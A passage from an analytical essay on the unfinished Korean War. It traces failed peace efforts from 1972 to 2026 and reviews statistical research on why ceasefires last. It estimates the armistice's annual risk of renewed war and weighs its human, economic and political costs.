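The next serious attempt came after Nixon's opening to China, when both Korean governments had reason to fear that their patrons would make deals without consulting them. In May 1972 Lee Hu-rak, South Korea's intelligence chief, went secretly to Pyongyang. On 4 July the two governments issued a joint statement, agreeing to seek unification peacefully and by their own efforts, and to put national unity above ideological differences. They also set up a telephone line and a coordinating committee.

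The statement required almost nothing specific of either side. The North took "by their own efforts" to mean that American troops should leave, and the South did not. In October President Park declared martial law and introduced a constitution that let him stay in power indefinitely. He justified this partly by saying that the talks required a stronger state. North Korea broke off the dialogue in August 1973, soon after agents from Lee's agency kidnapped the opposition politician Kim Dae-jung in Tokyo. By then Kim Il Sung had little hope of using the talks to change the government in Seoul, so the kidnapping was probably a pretext as well as a grievance.

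The Basic Agreement of December 1991 was far more specific. The two governments promised to respect each other's systems, stay out of each other's internal affairs, and not slander or attack each other. USIP says it would essentially have been a peace agreement between the Koreas if both had kept their promises. But they did not recognise each other as states, and the preamble described their relationship as a special one, formed temporarily on the way to unification.

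Diplomats were also discussing "cross-recognition", in which the Soviet Union and China would recognise South Korea while the United States and Japan recognised the North. South Korea established relations with Moscow in 1990 and Beijing in 1992 and then, according to USIP, stopped pursuing the rest of the plan. Washington and Tokyo never recognised the North. This taught Pyongyang that the other side may abandon a bargain once it has received its half.

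The two Koreas also pledged to keep nuclear weapons off the peninsula, but they could not agree on how to inspect each other's sites. In March 1993 the North announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then the joint commissions created under the Basic Agreement had stopped meeting.

### The Four-Party Talks, 1996 to 1999

In April 1996 President Clinton and South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, proposed that the two Koreas, the United States and China negotiate a replacement for the armistice. North Korea, which was suffering a famine, took more than a year to accept. The four governments met in Geneva six times between December 1997 and August 1999.

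The parties never agreed on what to discuss. The North wanted the withdrawal of American troops on the agenda, and the United States refused. USIP also blames Washington and Seoul for conceiving the talks hastily. American officials had not always ruled out withdrawal. In 1954 Dulles told allies privately that all American and UN forces might leave as part of a general settlement, but he was thinking of a unified, non-communist Korea. Withdrawal in the 1990s would have left South Korea facing the northern army with a treaty in place of American troops.

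### Panmunjom and Hanoi, 2018 and 2019

In October 2007 the leaders of the two Koreas agreed to work towards a meeting of three or four heads of state that would declare the war over. In the Panmunjom Declaration of 27 April 2018, Kim Jong Un and Moon Jae-in said they would declare an end to the war that year, seek talks with the United States and possibly China on turning the armistice into a peace treaty, and pursue a peninsula without nuclear weapons.

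In June Kim and Trump signed a short statement in Singapore. They promised new relations and a lasting peace regime, and Kim committed to work towards complete denuclearisation. They set no timetable or method of verification, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Touted a 'Very Special Relationship' With Kim Jong Un* points out. The North argued for taking the steps in the order the statement listed them, with new relations first and disarmament third. American officials wanted the North to account for its nuclear programme before they agreed to an end-of-war declaration. After the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, visited Pyongyang in July, the North complained that he had talked only about disarmament and avoided the subject of a peace regime.

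In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the United Nations lifted its main economic sanctions from 2016 and 2017. Trump wanted him to give up more, including sites outside Yongbyon, and the summit ended early. An end-of-war declaration was probably not what divided them, since Vox had reported beforehand that negotiators had tentatively agreed to one, along with liaison offices. Kim's offer would have removed most of Trump's economic pressure while Kim kept his warheads. Kim would have given up a complex that took decades to build in return for sanctions relief that the Security Council could revoke, though China and Russia might have blocked it from doing so.

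The failure also ended the North's talks with Seoul. According to USIP, North Korea lost interest when it realised that the United States would not grant the sanctions relief Moon had seemed to promise.

### Why the attempts kept failing

Most of these attempts did not settle who should govern Korea. South Korea's constitution defines its territory as the whole peninsula, and for most of its history North Korea also claimed to represent all Koreans. At Geneva each side wanted elections on terms it could win. In 1972 and 1991 the two governments avoided the problem by describing unification as something they would achieve together later, which let them promise peace without either accepting the other as permanent.

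North Korea's nuclear programme added a dispute about who should move first. The United States wanted the North to disarm before it received recognition and sanctions relief, and the North wanted recognition and relief first. In 2005, in talks that also included South Korea, China, Japan and Russia, they agreed to proceed "action for action", but the process broke down in 2008 over how to verify the North's account of its nuclear work.

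The underlying difficulty is the commitment problem, which moving in steps only partly solves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a northern leader assigns a value of 100 to a deal that the United States keeps, 0 to the present standoff, and −300 to being disarmed and then betrayed. If he must disarm completely before receiving anything, and p is the chance that the Americans keep their word, the deal is worth 100p − 300(1 − p) to him. That is better than the standoff only if p is above 75 per cent.

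If the deal is divided into ten equal steps, he still needs to be 75 per cent sure at each step, but he loses only 30 instead of 300 if the Americans break a promise. The Americans also have more reason to keep their word early on, because cheating at the second step would forfeit the other eight. At the last step they have nothing left to forfeit, so he has his original worry again. If that step means surrendering his last usable warheads, he may prefer to stop at the ninth. The South and the United States face the same problem if the last step is the departure of American troops.

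Those troops are in South Korea under the Mutual Defense Treaty of 1953, so they could legally stay after a peace treaty with the North if Seoul and Washington wished, though the politics are less simple. The United Nations Command (UNC) dates from a Security Council resolution of July 1950, and an end-of-war declaration would not dissolve it. But much of its work is maintaining the armistice, so North Korea would have a good argument for closing it. In November 1975 the UN General Assembly adopted two rival resolutions on the Command. One, backed by supporters of the South, tied its dissolution to new arrangements for keeping the armistice, and the other, backed by supporters of the North, called for its dissolution and the withdrawal of all foreign troops under the UN flag.

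### How unusual a war without a treaty is

Most recent wars between states have ended without a treaty, although Korea is often described as an oddity because its war never formally ended. Fazal (2013), in *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War*, used a new data set to show that treaties were the normal way to conclude a war until about 1950 and then became much rarer. She writes in a summary of the study, *Where Have All the Peace Treaties Gone?* (The Global Observatory, 2013), that nearly all wars between states ended with a treaty around 1900 and that fewer than half do today. *The Vanishing Peace*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, San Diego, puts the share since the Second World War at under a third.

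Fazal attributes this to the laws of war becoming more demanding. Governments that sign a peace treaty admit that they were at war, which makes it harder to deny that those laws applied to them. Their soldiers and leaders might then be punished for violations. So governments avoid both declarations of war and peace treaties, and describe their wars with terms such as "police action".

Truman accepted that label for Korea in June 1950. But the governments went to Geneva to make peace and failed because they could not agree on how to choose a government for Korea, so fear of prosecution does not explain why there is no treaty. *The Vanishing Peace* starts from the observation that belligerents have become reluctant to make formal concessions, especially to renounce claims to territory. That fits Korea better, because the armies stopped near the line where they had started and neither Korean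 government had to renounce anything.

States can also live at peace without a treaty. The Soviet Union and Japan never signed one for the Second World War because they could not agree on who owned several islands north of Japan. Their 1956 joint declaration ended the state of war and restored diplomatic relations but left the islands for later. They disputed only a small part of Japan's former territory, whereas each Korean government claimed all of the other's. A declaration in Korea without mutual recognition would therefore achieve much less.

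Fazal also notes that wars ending in formal agreements tend to be followed by longer peace. This is weak evidence that signing a Korean treaty would help, because governments that have already resolved their quarrel are the most likely to sign, and their peace might have lasted anyway.

### The argument over a treaty or a declaration

Supporters of a treaty argue that the armistice keeps the danger of war alive. Truthdig's *It's Time To End the Forever War on the Korean Peninsula* (2023) warns that military exercises and tit-for-tat provocations could cause an accident, which could now lead to nuclear war. It argues that deterrence has failed to make the North disarm, and that the United States should accept the North as a nuclear state, begin arms control, move towards diplomatic relations and then sign a treaty. Moon wanted to start with an end-of-war declaration, which he presented as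 a political gesture that would leave the armistice and the American troops in place.

Breen (2026) writes in *NK peace* that South Korea and the United States avoided a treaty because nobody trusted the North to honour it and because it would give Pyongyang a powerful argument for removing American protection. Klingner (2020), in *Ending the Korean War Won't Stop North Korea From Causing Chaos*, adds that supporters of declaring the war over have not named anything the North would give in return. He thinks a treaty should come after the North has pulled back its artillery, accepted verification and made real progress on nuclear disarmament.

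Klingner also argues that strong armed forces have kept the peace, while the armistice has only provided a framework. Supporters of a settlement can reply that, if he is right, governments could replace the armistice and keep the forces, and little would change.

His best answer is that the forces depend on political support. Once officials in Washington and Seoul announce that the war is over, voters and legislators may ask why they are still paying for a garrison, and Kim faces no such pressure at home. This is a serious risk, but it exists even without a treaty. In August 2026 Trump ordered a substantial cut in joint exercises with South Korea, citing his good relationship with Kim.

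Supporters reply more strongly that the North has been adding to its arsenal while the United States waits for disarmament, so a treaty that must come after disarmament may never come. The American government did not seem troubled by this in 2023, when Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, told Congress that he would rather focus on "the immediate problem" than on a treaty.

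Opponents can still object that declaring the war over would not remove any mines or settle any boundary. The recent clashes have come from problems such as an unclear line on land, a disputed one at sea and unanswered messages. Governments could deal with all of these in a treaty, or under the armistice if the North agreed to talk. A declaration alone would probably do little good, and its main drawback would be a long argument over the future of the UNC.

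### "Two hostile states"

At a party meeting in late December 2023, Kim Jong Un said that the two Koreas were now two hostile states at war, no longer one people, and that the North would not seek reunification with the South. In January 2024 he asked parliament to write this into the constitution. His government closed the agencies that handled relations with Seoul and pulled down a large arch in Pyongyang that celebrated reunification.

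This could in theory remove the oldest obstacle to a settlement. Two governments that accept each other as separate states can sign an ordinary treaty, as East and West Germany did in 1972, when they agreed to respect each other's borders. But Kim has not accepted the South's right to exist undisturbed. In the same speech he said the constitution should provide for occupying the South and absorbing it if war broke out. He also rejected the Northern Limit Line, so he and Seoul would still disagree about where the border lies.

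His reasons are uncertain. He may want to protect his people from southern influence, since films and music from a richer country are harder to dismiss when its people are considered kin. He may also find it easier to justify aiming nuclear weapons at foreigners than at fellow Koreans. And if the South is just another country, he can deal with Washington without it. Breen expects him to prefer that and to be in a stronger position than in 2018 because of his larger arsenal and partnership with Russia.

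### The offers of 2025 and 2026

President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, has tried to remove the North's reasons for hostility. In August 2025 he promised not to absorb the North or commit hostile acts, and to respect its political system. A year later he proposed that the two Koreas and the United States hold talks on ending the war, with or without China, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee urges Korean Peninsula peace talks involving United States, China*. He said the talks could also look for ways to curb the North's nuclear programme, but he did not ask it to disarm first. Sajid (2026) reported in *South Korea calls for inter-Korean talks to officially end Korean War* that the North had not responded to Lee's overtures since he took office.

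Lee then placed his hopes in Washington. In a speech an aide read for him on 18 September 2026, he said a hand was "tapping the door" for new talks between the United States and the North, and promised to help turn them into talks on ending the war, according to The Korea Times' *Lee reaffirms commitment to establishing peace regime on Korean Peninsula* (2026).

On 21 November The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had discussed formally declaring an end to the war as a first step towards a summit between Trump and Kim. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump sought Kim summit before Asia trip* summarises the report, which cites officials familiar with the negotiations. The Americans also considered opening liaison offices and issuing a statement that would neither recognise the North as a nuclear state nor demand that it dismantle its weapons. In return the North would limit its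 nuclear and missile tests. The two sides explored a meeting around Trump's trip to Asia that month, but the North set conditions that the Americans could not accept. The report does not specify those conditions.

The details remain uncertain, because a Trump administration official denied any push for a summit and the White House said its position on denuclearisation had not changed. If the report is right, the United States was considering an offer it had withheld from Moon from 2018 to 2021 and was ready to set aside its demand for disarmament, at least in the opening statement. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser who has negotiated with the North, told the newspaper that many experts now think talks may have to focus on arms control, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s renewed outreach to Kim Jong Un stalls*.

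The North seems to value a declaration less than it did in 2018. When Moon raised the idea again in September 2021, Kim Yo Jong called it admirable but said the United States and South Korea must first drop their hostile attitude. On 4 November 2026 she again said that nothing could be solved until the United States ended its "hostile policy". Lim Eul-chul, a professor at Kyungnam University in South Korea, told Korea JoongAng Daily that the North sees closer ties with Russia and China as safer than meeting Trump.

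The Wall Street Journal also reported that White House officials had sent someone to wait outside the North Korean mission in New York and give a passing diplomat a letter from Trump to Kim. The diplomat later threw the letter down, unopened, in front of an American representative at a UN meeting.

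## Judging how durable the halt is

With no settlement in sight, peace in Korea depends on the armistice. It has held for 73 years, and people often take that as proof that it is stable. Political scientists have compared dozens of other ceasefires to find out why some last, and their data also give a rough idea of how often old ones break. The figure that matters for Korea is the annual risk of resumption, the chance that a halted war restarts in a given year.

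### Three ways a ceasefire can fail

Virginia Page Fortna has done much of the statistical work on ceasefires between states. She starts from the fact that nobody can force two states to keep a ceasefire. Each side holds its fire because it expects the other to shoot back, and *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004) describes three ways this can go wrong.

One side may decide that it would gain by attacking. Monitors and buffer zones make a surprise attack harder, and a guarantee from an outside power makes the resulting war more damaging to the attacker.

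Two sides that both want peace can also go to war because neither is sure what the other intends. If striking first gives an advantage, a suspicious troop movement may be enough to start a war. Neutral monitors can establish who broke the rules, and a government that lets them in signals that it is probably not planning an attack. In 1967 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told the UN force on his border with Israel to leave. Israel took this as a sign of war and attacked first.

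Finally, soldiers may stray over the line or open fire without orders, and retaliation may escalate into a war. If leaders can complain to a commission, they have an alternative to ignoring the incident, which looks weak, or shooting back.

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) Fortna tested whether terms that deal with these dangers make peace last longer. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that a war resumes in a given period if peace has lasted until then. After allowing for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how strong the two sides were, she found that stronger agreements went with longer peace. She singled out demilitarized zones, joint commissions, peacekeepers and explicit outside guarantees, and Korea had some form of all four by the end of 1953. Her list does not include limits on arms, which fits Korea, where those limits collapsed within four years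 and no war followed.

### The selection problem

The numbers in *Interstate Peacekeeping* come from 48 ceasefires between 1946 and 1997. Fortna treated each pair of enemies as a separate case, so the Korean armistice appears four times, with the United States and South Korea each paired with North Korea and China. By January 1998, 21 of the 48 had ended in another war between the same two states.

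Peacekeepers tend to go where war is most likely to resume, so a simple comparison makes them look harmful. Fortna compares them to police, who patrol most where crime is worst. War resumed in 18 of the 34 cases with peacekeepers or unarmed monitors (53 per cent), and in only 3 of the 14 cases without them (21 per cent). But most of those 14 wars ended in a clear victory, such as Britain's over Argentina in 1982, and peace was likely to last after them anyway.

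The selection problem affects every term in an agreement. Enemies who expect trouble may insist on detailed terms, which would make strong agreements look useless because they often fail. Strong agreements will instead look better than they are if only enemies who already want peace accept strict terms. A sceptic can go further and argue that an agreement merely reflects how likely peace was before anyone signed.

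In *Peace Time* (2018, first published in 2004), Fortna concludes that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace is hardest to keep. If so, simple comparisons make agreements look worse than they are. Her peacekeeping study controlled for about ten other factors, including how the war ended, the history of conflict between the two states and whether they were neighbours. After these adjustments, the risk of another war was 85 per cent lower with unarmed monitors than without peacekeepers, and 90 per cent lower with armed troops. The number of peacekeepers made no difference.

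If two enemies without peacekeepers had a 5 per cent risk of war each year, a figure invented for illustration, their chance of staying at peace for twenty years would be about 36 per cent. Cutting the annual risk by 85 per cent, to 0.75 per cent, would raise that chance to 86 per cent.

An effect this large deserves some suspicion. Fortna had 21 resumed wars and about ten control variables, or about two wars per variable, and 19 of her 48 cases are Arab-Israeli. She could not model the two outcomes together, because that requires something that affects where peacekeepers go but not how long peace lasts, and she knew of nothing suitable. If she left out a factor that affects both, the estimate is wrong.

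Korea also makes monitoring look more effective than the evidence there supports. Fortna counts the neutral inspectors of the NNSC as monitors, so the armistice supplies four of her 26 monitored cases, none of which broke down. But the inspectors stopped visiting the ports in 1956, and she acknowledges in a note that nuclear deterrence makes Korea "overdetermined", meaning that it might well have stayed at peace without monitors. Her evidence from elsewhere is better. Observers from the Organization of American States went to the border between El Salvador and Honduras after the two countries' 1969 war, and had to return more than once because clashes that died down in their presence flared up after they left.

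### Researchers who doubt the agreements

In "The Precarious Nature of Peace" (1999), Suzanne Werner studied wars from 1816 to 1992 and argued that peace fails mostly because the balance of power changes after a war and one side then wants better terms. In her data, guarantees and enforcement by outsiders were associated with a higher risk of renewed war, though she noted that this could be due to the selection problem. Fortna also found that shifts in power were associated with renewed war, but pointed out that a government planning a war builds up its army first, so the plan for war may cause the shift.

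Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that strong agreements can help states cooperate, but argue that a ceasefire lasts only while its terms match what each side expects to get from more fighting. On this view, outsiders who stop a war early leave both armies believing they could have won. Pechenkina (2020), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, found some support for this by comparing similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without outside pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, while military pressure was associated with longer peace.

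*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) challenges Fortna most directly. It extends her data to cover 1914 to 2001 and finds that the strength of an agreement had "almost no impact" on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the winner replaced the loser's government, although this effect faded over time if the new government was a puppet and not a democracy.

Two teams using overlapping data thus reached opposite conclusions about agreements, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the period and the choice of controls. The longer period includes the world wars and their settlements, when UN peacekeeping did not exist. That is a good reason to trust Fortna more on peacekeepers but a weaker one on the other terms, since states had written demilitarized zones into agreements before 1945.

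Korea fits the sceptics' view fairly well. Neither side had managed to replace the other's government, and after two years of stalemate both armies had a good idea of what more fighting would bring.

The joint commission stopped meeting in 1991 and war has not resumed, but this is a weak test of Fortna's view. If the loss of the commission doubled the annual risk of war from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of 35 years without war would fall only from 70 to 49 per cent, so the absence of war since 1991 is little evidence either way.

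### Three other halts

**The Arab-Israeli armistices of 1949.** Israel's armistices with Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria were, like the Korean one, military, temporary and supervised by joint commissions. A UN officer chaired each commission and could break a tie, which nobody could do in the Korean MAC. The commissions still became places for trading accusations, and they had largely stopped working by the mid-1950s. Israel and Syria also fought over the demilitarized areas between them because Syria rejected Israel's claim to sovereignty there.

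Counting from the end of the fighting, Israel's peace with Egypt lasted not quite 8 years, with Syria and Jordan 18 and a half, and with Lebanon 33. After the Suez war of 1956, a UN force kept the Egyptian border mostly quiet, but it needed Egypt's permission to stay, and Nasser sent it away. The American garrison in South Korea needs only Seoul's permission, so North Korea cannot send it away.

**Cyprus since 1974.** Turkey invaded Cyprus in July 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek military government. One ceasefire broke down after sixteen days, when Turkish troops advanced again. The next began on 16 August and has held for 52 years, with Turkey occupying more than a third of the island and UN soldiers patrolling a buffer zone. The two sides never signed a formal ceasefire agreement, so the UN force recorded where the armies stood and treated those positions as the lines each side had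 to keep to.

Cyprus therefore does not fit well with the claim that peace depends on strong written terms, though it supports the case for peacekeepers. A simpler explanation for the quiet is that Turkey already held what it wanted and the Greek Cypriots could not hope to take it back. Critics of peacekeeping argue that the quiet has also removed any urgency about a settlement, and in 2004 Greek Cypriot voters rejected a UN plan for reunification. Fortna replies that UN troops in the Sinai after 1973 made it easier for Egypt and Israel to negotiate their peace treaty.

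**Nagorno-Karabakh, 1994 to 2023.** Armenians and Azerbaijanis fought over this mainly Armenian region of Azerbaijan as the Soviet Union broke up. The ceasefire of May 1994 left Armenian forces holding the region and a wide belt of land around it. Only a handful of international observers monitored the line, and there were no peacekeepers. Azerbaijan never accepted the loss, and it used its large oil income to buy modern weapons, including Turkish and Israeli drones.

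Four days of fighting in April 2016 changed little, but in the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan won back most of the Armenian-held territory in a 44-day war that killed about 7,000 people. Russia sent about 2,000 peacekeepers, but they did not prevent Azerbaijan from taking the rest in a single day in September 2023, after which more than 100,000 Armenians fled. The two governments initialled a peace treaty in August 2025, when Armenians no longer held any of the disputed territory.

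Karabakh best supports Werner's argument, because the side that had lost the war grew stronger and then attacked. In Korea the balance of power shifted at least as much, but mostly towards the South, whose main ally opposed another attempt to unify the country by force. More recently the North has gained nuclear weapons and a partnership with Russia, which is less reassuring.

### How often old ceasefires break

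The dates of all 48 ceasefires in Fortna's appendix give a rough base rate. The table counts pair-years, each of which is one pair of enemies at peace for one year. It leaves out North and South Vietnam because South Vietnam ceased to exist the day that war ended.

| Age of the ceasefire | Wars resumed | Pair-years observed | Resumptions per pair-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 7 | 41 | 17% |
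| Years 2 to 10 | 8 | 311 | 2.6% |
| After 10 years | 6 | 459 | 1.3% |

The risk that fighting resumes falls steeply as a halt ages. Fortna and Werner both found that peace is weakest at the start. Fearon's bargaining theory would suggest the opposite, since two sides that have just tested each other's strength should have the least reason to fight again.

The rates are rough because the cases are not independent. Five of the seven failures in the first year were one event, the renewed Arab-Israeli fighting of October 1948, and five of the six later failures also involved Israel. Korea accounts for about 138 of the 459 pair-years in the bottom row, so part of Korea's apparent safety comes from counting its record four times. Without Korea, the rate after ten years is 1.9 per cent.

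Old ceasefires have continued to break since Fortna's data end. India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kargil in 1999, 27 years after their previous war, and the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, 12 years after the Gulf War ceasefire. The ceasefire in Karabakh held for 26 years before it broke.

There is much more data on civil wars. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts between 1989 and 2020. Many were verbal or one-sided, so they are a poor guide to an armistice between large armies. The Korean War was partly a civil war, but no other halted civil war combines two recognised governments, a foreign garrison and nuclear weapons.

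### What 73 years without war can show

Suppose the Korean War has the same chance, p, of resuming every year. The chance that it doesn't resume in a given year is 1 − p, so the chance that it doesn't resume for 73 years in a row is (1 − p)^73. If p is 1 per cent, that is about 48 per cent.

The 73-year record is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any constant risk from zero up to about 4 per cent a year. If the annual risk p were 4 per cent, the chance of a 73-year run, (1 − p)^73, would be about 0.05, and a higher risk would make it smaller. The record does not show that the risk is likely to be as high as 4 per cent.

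| Annual risk | Chance of lasting 73 years | Chance of lasting another 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 69% | 61% |
| 1% | 48% | 37% |
| 2% | 23% | 13% |
| 4% | 5% | 2% |

The last column is the one that matters to anyone who wants a permanent peace. A 90 per cent chance of lasting a century requires a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, one-fortieth of the limit the Korean record can establish. It would take about 3,000 quiet years to show, with the same confidence and from the record alone, that the risk was that low.

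Laplace's rule of succession starts by assuming that every level of annual risk is equally likely, and then estimates the chance of war next year as 1 in 75, or 1.3 per cent. On the same assumption, the armistice has about a 43 per cent chance of surviving another century. The starting assumption is arbitrary and probably too gloomy, since it gives an annual risk of 90 per cent the same weight as one of 1 per cent. But the resulting estimate is close to the rate for ceasefires older than ten years.

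By 2019 the ceasefire in Karabakh had lasted 25 years, which by the same calculation ruled out only annual risks of collapse above about 11 per cent.

### Where the sum can mislead

The risk probably changes over time. If it falls as peace ages, as Fortna's data suggest, the armistice may be safer now than its average over 73 years. However, a falling rate across many ceasefires does not prove that any one of them gets safer. Suppose 100 wars are halted, half with a constant 10 per cent risk of resuming each year and half with a constant 1 per cent. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After twenty years, about 47 halts remain, and their average risk is about 2.2 per cent, because most of the dangerous ones have broken. Even if this explains the falling rate, the armistice's long life is a good sign for Korea, because it suggests that the risk was low from the start, but it does not show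 that a fragile peace becomes robust by lasting.

People also study Korea because its halt lasted. If twenty wars were halted and each had a 4 per cent risk of resuming every year, about one halt would be expected to last 73 years by luck, and researchers would study that one. This explanation is weaker if there were few halts to choose from. Fortna's list has only four that began by July 1953: two in Palestine, one in Kashmir and the Korean one. At 4 per cent a year each, the chance that at least one of the four would last 73 years is about 19 per cent. Adding halts missing from her list, such as the one in the unfinished civil war between Beijing and Taipei, raises that figure. The Korean halt could therefore have lasted by luck even if the yearly risk was high, but this is fairly unlikely.

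Risk also varies widely from year to year. Suppose that five crisis years, such as 1968, 1976 or 1994, each carried a 10 per cent chance of war, and the other 68 years only 0.2 per cent. The chance of getting through all 73 would be 52 per cent, close to the figure for a steady 1 per cent a year. Most of the danger would then have come in a few weeks when individual leaders made good decisions. Future risk would depend mainly on how often such crises arise and how well governments handle them, and the long quiet periods would be weak evidence about either.

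The result also depends on what counts as a resumed war. Fortna used the definition from the Correlates of War project, an academic database with a threshold of about 1,000 battle deaths. Fighting between Ethiopia and Somalia that killed about 300 people in 1987 therefore did not count as a failure of peace. The deaths in Korea from October 1966 to October 1969, mentioned earlier, total 771. With a low enough threshold, the armistice would count as having failed in its second decade.

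The past 73 years are also not a reliable guide to the next 73. For most of that time North Korea had no nuclear weapons, at least one of its patrons had reasons to restrain it, and its official aim was reunification. If those conditions kept the peace, the record is partly out of date.

### Forecasts of war

Unlike the sum, forecasters can take recent events into account. In October 2017, John Brennan, a former director of the CIA, put the chance of a military conflict with North Korea at 20 to 25 per cent. Two months later, Senator Lindsey Graham put the chance that Trump would attack the North at 30 per cent. A 20 per cent risk in a single year would reduce the chance of lasting peace as much as a 1 per cent annual risk over 22 years. Both men were giving informal opinions in public, and Graham may also have wanted to frighten Pyongyang.

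In January 2024 Robert Carlin, a former American intelligence official, and Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist who had visited North Korea's nuclear sites, went further. They wrote on the website 38 North that the peninsula was more dangerous than at any time since June 1950 and that Kim Jong Un had made a strategic decision to go to war. They did not say when or how he would do so, and they gave no probability. Nearly three years without a war count somewhat against their claim, but without that information it is hard to say how much.

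The base rate for old ceasefires and the Korean record together suggest that the annual risk of another full-scale war is between 0.5 and 2 per cent. That range is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to the North's new weapons could reasonably choose a higher one. Even an annual risk of 0.5 per cent means about a two in five chance of full-scale war within a century.

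## What the halt has saved and what it has cost

The armistice has shaped 73 years of life in two countries, and judging it means weighing that as well as the risk of another war. The judgment depends heavily on whether one compares the armistice with more fighting in 1953 or with a peace that nobody managed to make.

### Deaths avoided and deaths since

The war killed two to three million people in 37 months, an average of 54,000 to 81,000 a month. Extending that rate to today gives no meaningful estimate of the lives the armistice saved, because the war would have ended in some other way long before now. Even the lower rate would give 47 million deaths, in a country that had about 30 million people in 1953.

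The last two years of the war are a better guide to the toll of continued fighting, because the front hardly moved. Chang's figures for American soldiers, Chinese soldiers and North Korean civilians killed then total about 242,000, or some 10,000 a month. Those figures exclude Korean soldiers on both sides, so each further year of stalemate would have killed well over 100,000 people.

Clashes since 1953 have killed far fewer people than the war did. The fighting of 1966 to 1969, the sea battle of 2002, the sinking of the *Cheonan* and the shelling of Yeonpyeong together killed 827. North Korean agents also killed 21 people in Rangoon in 1983 with a bomb meant for South Korea's president, and 115 in 1987 by blowing up a Korean Air flight. The total of 963 omits many smaller incidents and most of the infiltrators who died, so the full toll may be several times higher. Even 5,000 deaths would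 be only about two weeks' toll at the rate of the war's last two years.

### What the South did with the time

South Korea's income per head was about 67 dollars in 1953. The Bank of Korea put it at 36,963 dollars for 2025, according to Financial News' *Is a $40,000 per capita income within reach?* (2026). American prices have risen about twelvefold since 1953, so the increase after inflation is roughly 45-fold, though the exchange rates of the 1950s make this a crude comparison.

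The bank's estimate for 2025 is 1.87 million won a head in the North and 52.57 million in the South, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). This gap of 28 to one is uncertain because the North has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s, so the bank values northern output at southern prices, as Jones explains in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*. Jones also notes that South Koreans live ten years longer, a comparison that does not depend on prices.

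Both halves of Korea lived under the same armistice, so it cannot by itself explain the South's growth. Most estimates put the North ahead in income per person until some time in the 1970s. The armistice stopped the destruction, and the American alliance gave the South aid, a market for its exports and lenders who expected the country to survive. The South probably could not have grown as much under shellfire, but how each economy fared also depended on its government's choices.

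South Korea took another 34 years to become a democracy. Student protests brought Rhee down in 1960, and the army seized power a year later. In May 1980 soldiers killed well over a hundred people in Gwangju, a southern city that had risen against military rule. Mass protests in 1987 forced the government to allow a direct presidential election.

The unfinished war helped South Korea's generals justify their rule, because they could treat opponents as northern sympathisers. President Yoon tried a similar argument for martial law in December 2024. The halt therefore probably brought democracy later than a real settlement would have, but made it more likely than continued war would have.

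### Soldiers and families

Nearly every able-bodied South Korean man still serves at least eighteen months in the armed forces, and the country's defence budget for 2026 is about 66 trillion won, between 2 and 3 per cent of national output. Northern men serve for up to ten years. The North reported spending just under 16 per cent of its state budget on the military throughout the past decade, according to the UN human rights office's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025). It spends a much larger share of its income on arms than the South does, but nobody outside the country knows the exact share.

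A peace settlement would not have spared South Korea all of this. The country would still have China and Russia nearby, and Germany kept conscription for two decades after reunification.

The war and the closed border also separated families. By late August 2026, 134,848 South Koreans had registered as having relatives in the North, and 32,948 of them were still alive, according to *Relatives from family separated by Korean War meet for 1st time* (The Korea Times, 2026). At the end of May 2023, 41,146 of 133,680 registrants were alive (The Korea Times, 2023). Allowing for new registrations, about 9,400 registrants died in the 39 months between the two counts, or eight a day.

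The two governments held 21 rounds of family reunions between 2000 and 2018 and have held none since. The last three rounds, between 2014 and 2018, brought together 526 families, and the North has not agreed to video calls. In September 2026 two cousins met in a third country, the first privately arranged reunion reported to Seoul in about two years. The northern cousin had been looking for an uncle who had died decades earlier.

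The armistice did not require any of this. Paragraph 59 let displaced civilians return home across the line and told both armies to help them. Hardly anyone crossed, and the two governments then kept the border shut. A peace that left Korea divided could have separated the same families unless it also opened the border, just as the division of Germany separated families there.

### Life in the North

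The North Korean famine of the 1990s caused the greatest loss of life in Korea since 1953. North Korea had lost the cheap fuel and other goods it received from the Soviet Union, floods had ruined harvests, and the state's food rationing had broken down. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West, in "The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact" (2001), estimated that the famine killed between 600,000 and one million people from 1995 to 2000. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek, in "Demographic Changes in North Korea: 1993–2008" (2012), estimated 240,000 to 420,000 deaths. Even the lowest figure is about 250 times the number of clash deaths given above.

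A UN commission of inquiry reported in February 2014 that the North's rulers had committed crimes against humanity, including murder, enslavement, torture and knowingly causing prolonged starvation. It estimated that four large political prison camps held between 80,000 and 120,000 people. In April 2026 the UN Human Rights Council (2026) again recorded "reasonable grounds to believe" that such crimes had been committed.

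The UN human rights office found in 2025 that conditions in North Korea had not improved since the inquiry and had worsened in many respects. At least four political prison camps were still operating, over 40 per cent of the population was undernourished, and since 2015 new laws had extended the death penalty to acts such as distributing foreign films. Former detainees did report slightly less violence by guards. The office relied largely on 314 interviews with victims and witnesses who had left the country, and people who leave are not a typical sample. The North rejects such findings, but it has admitted only one UN special rapporteur, in 2017, to study the rights of disabled people.

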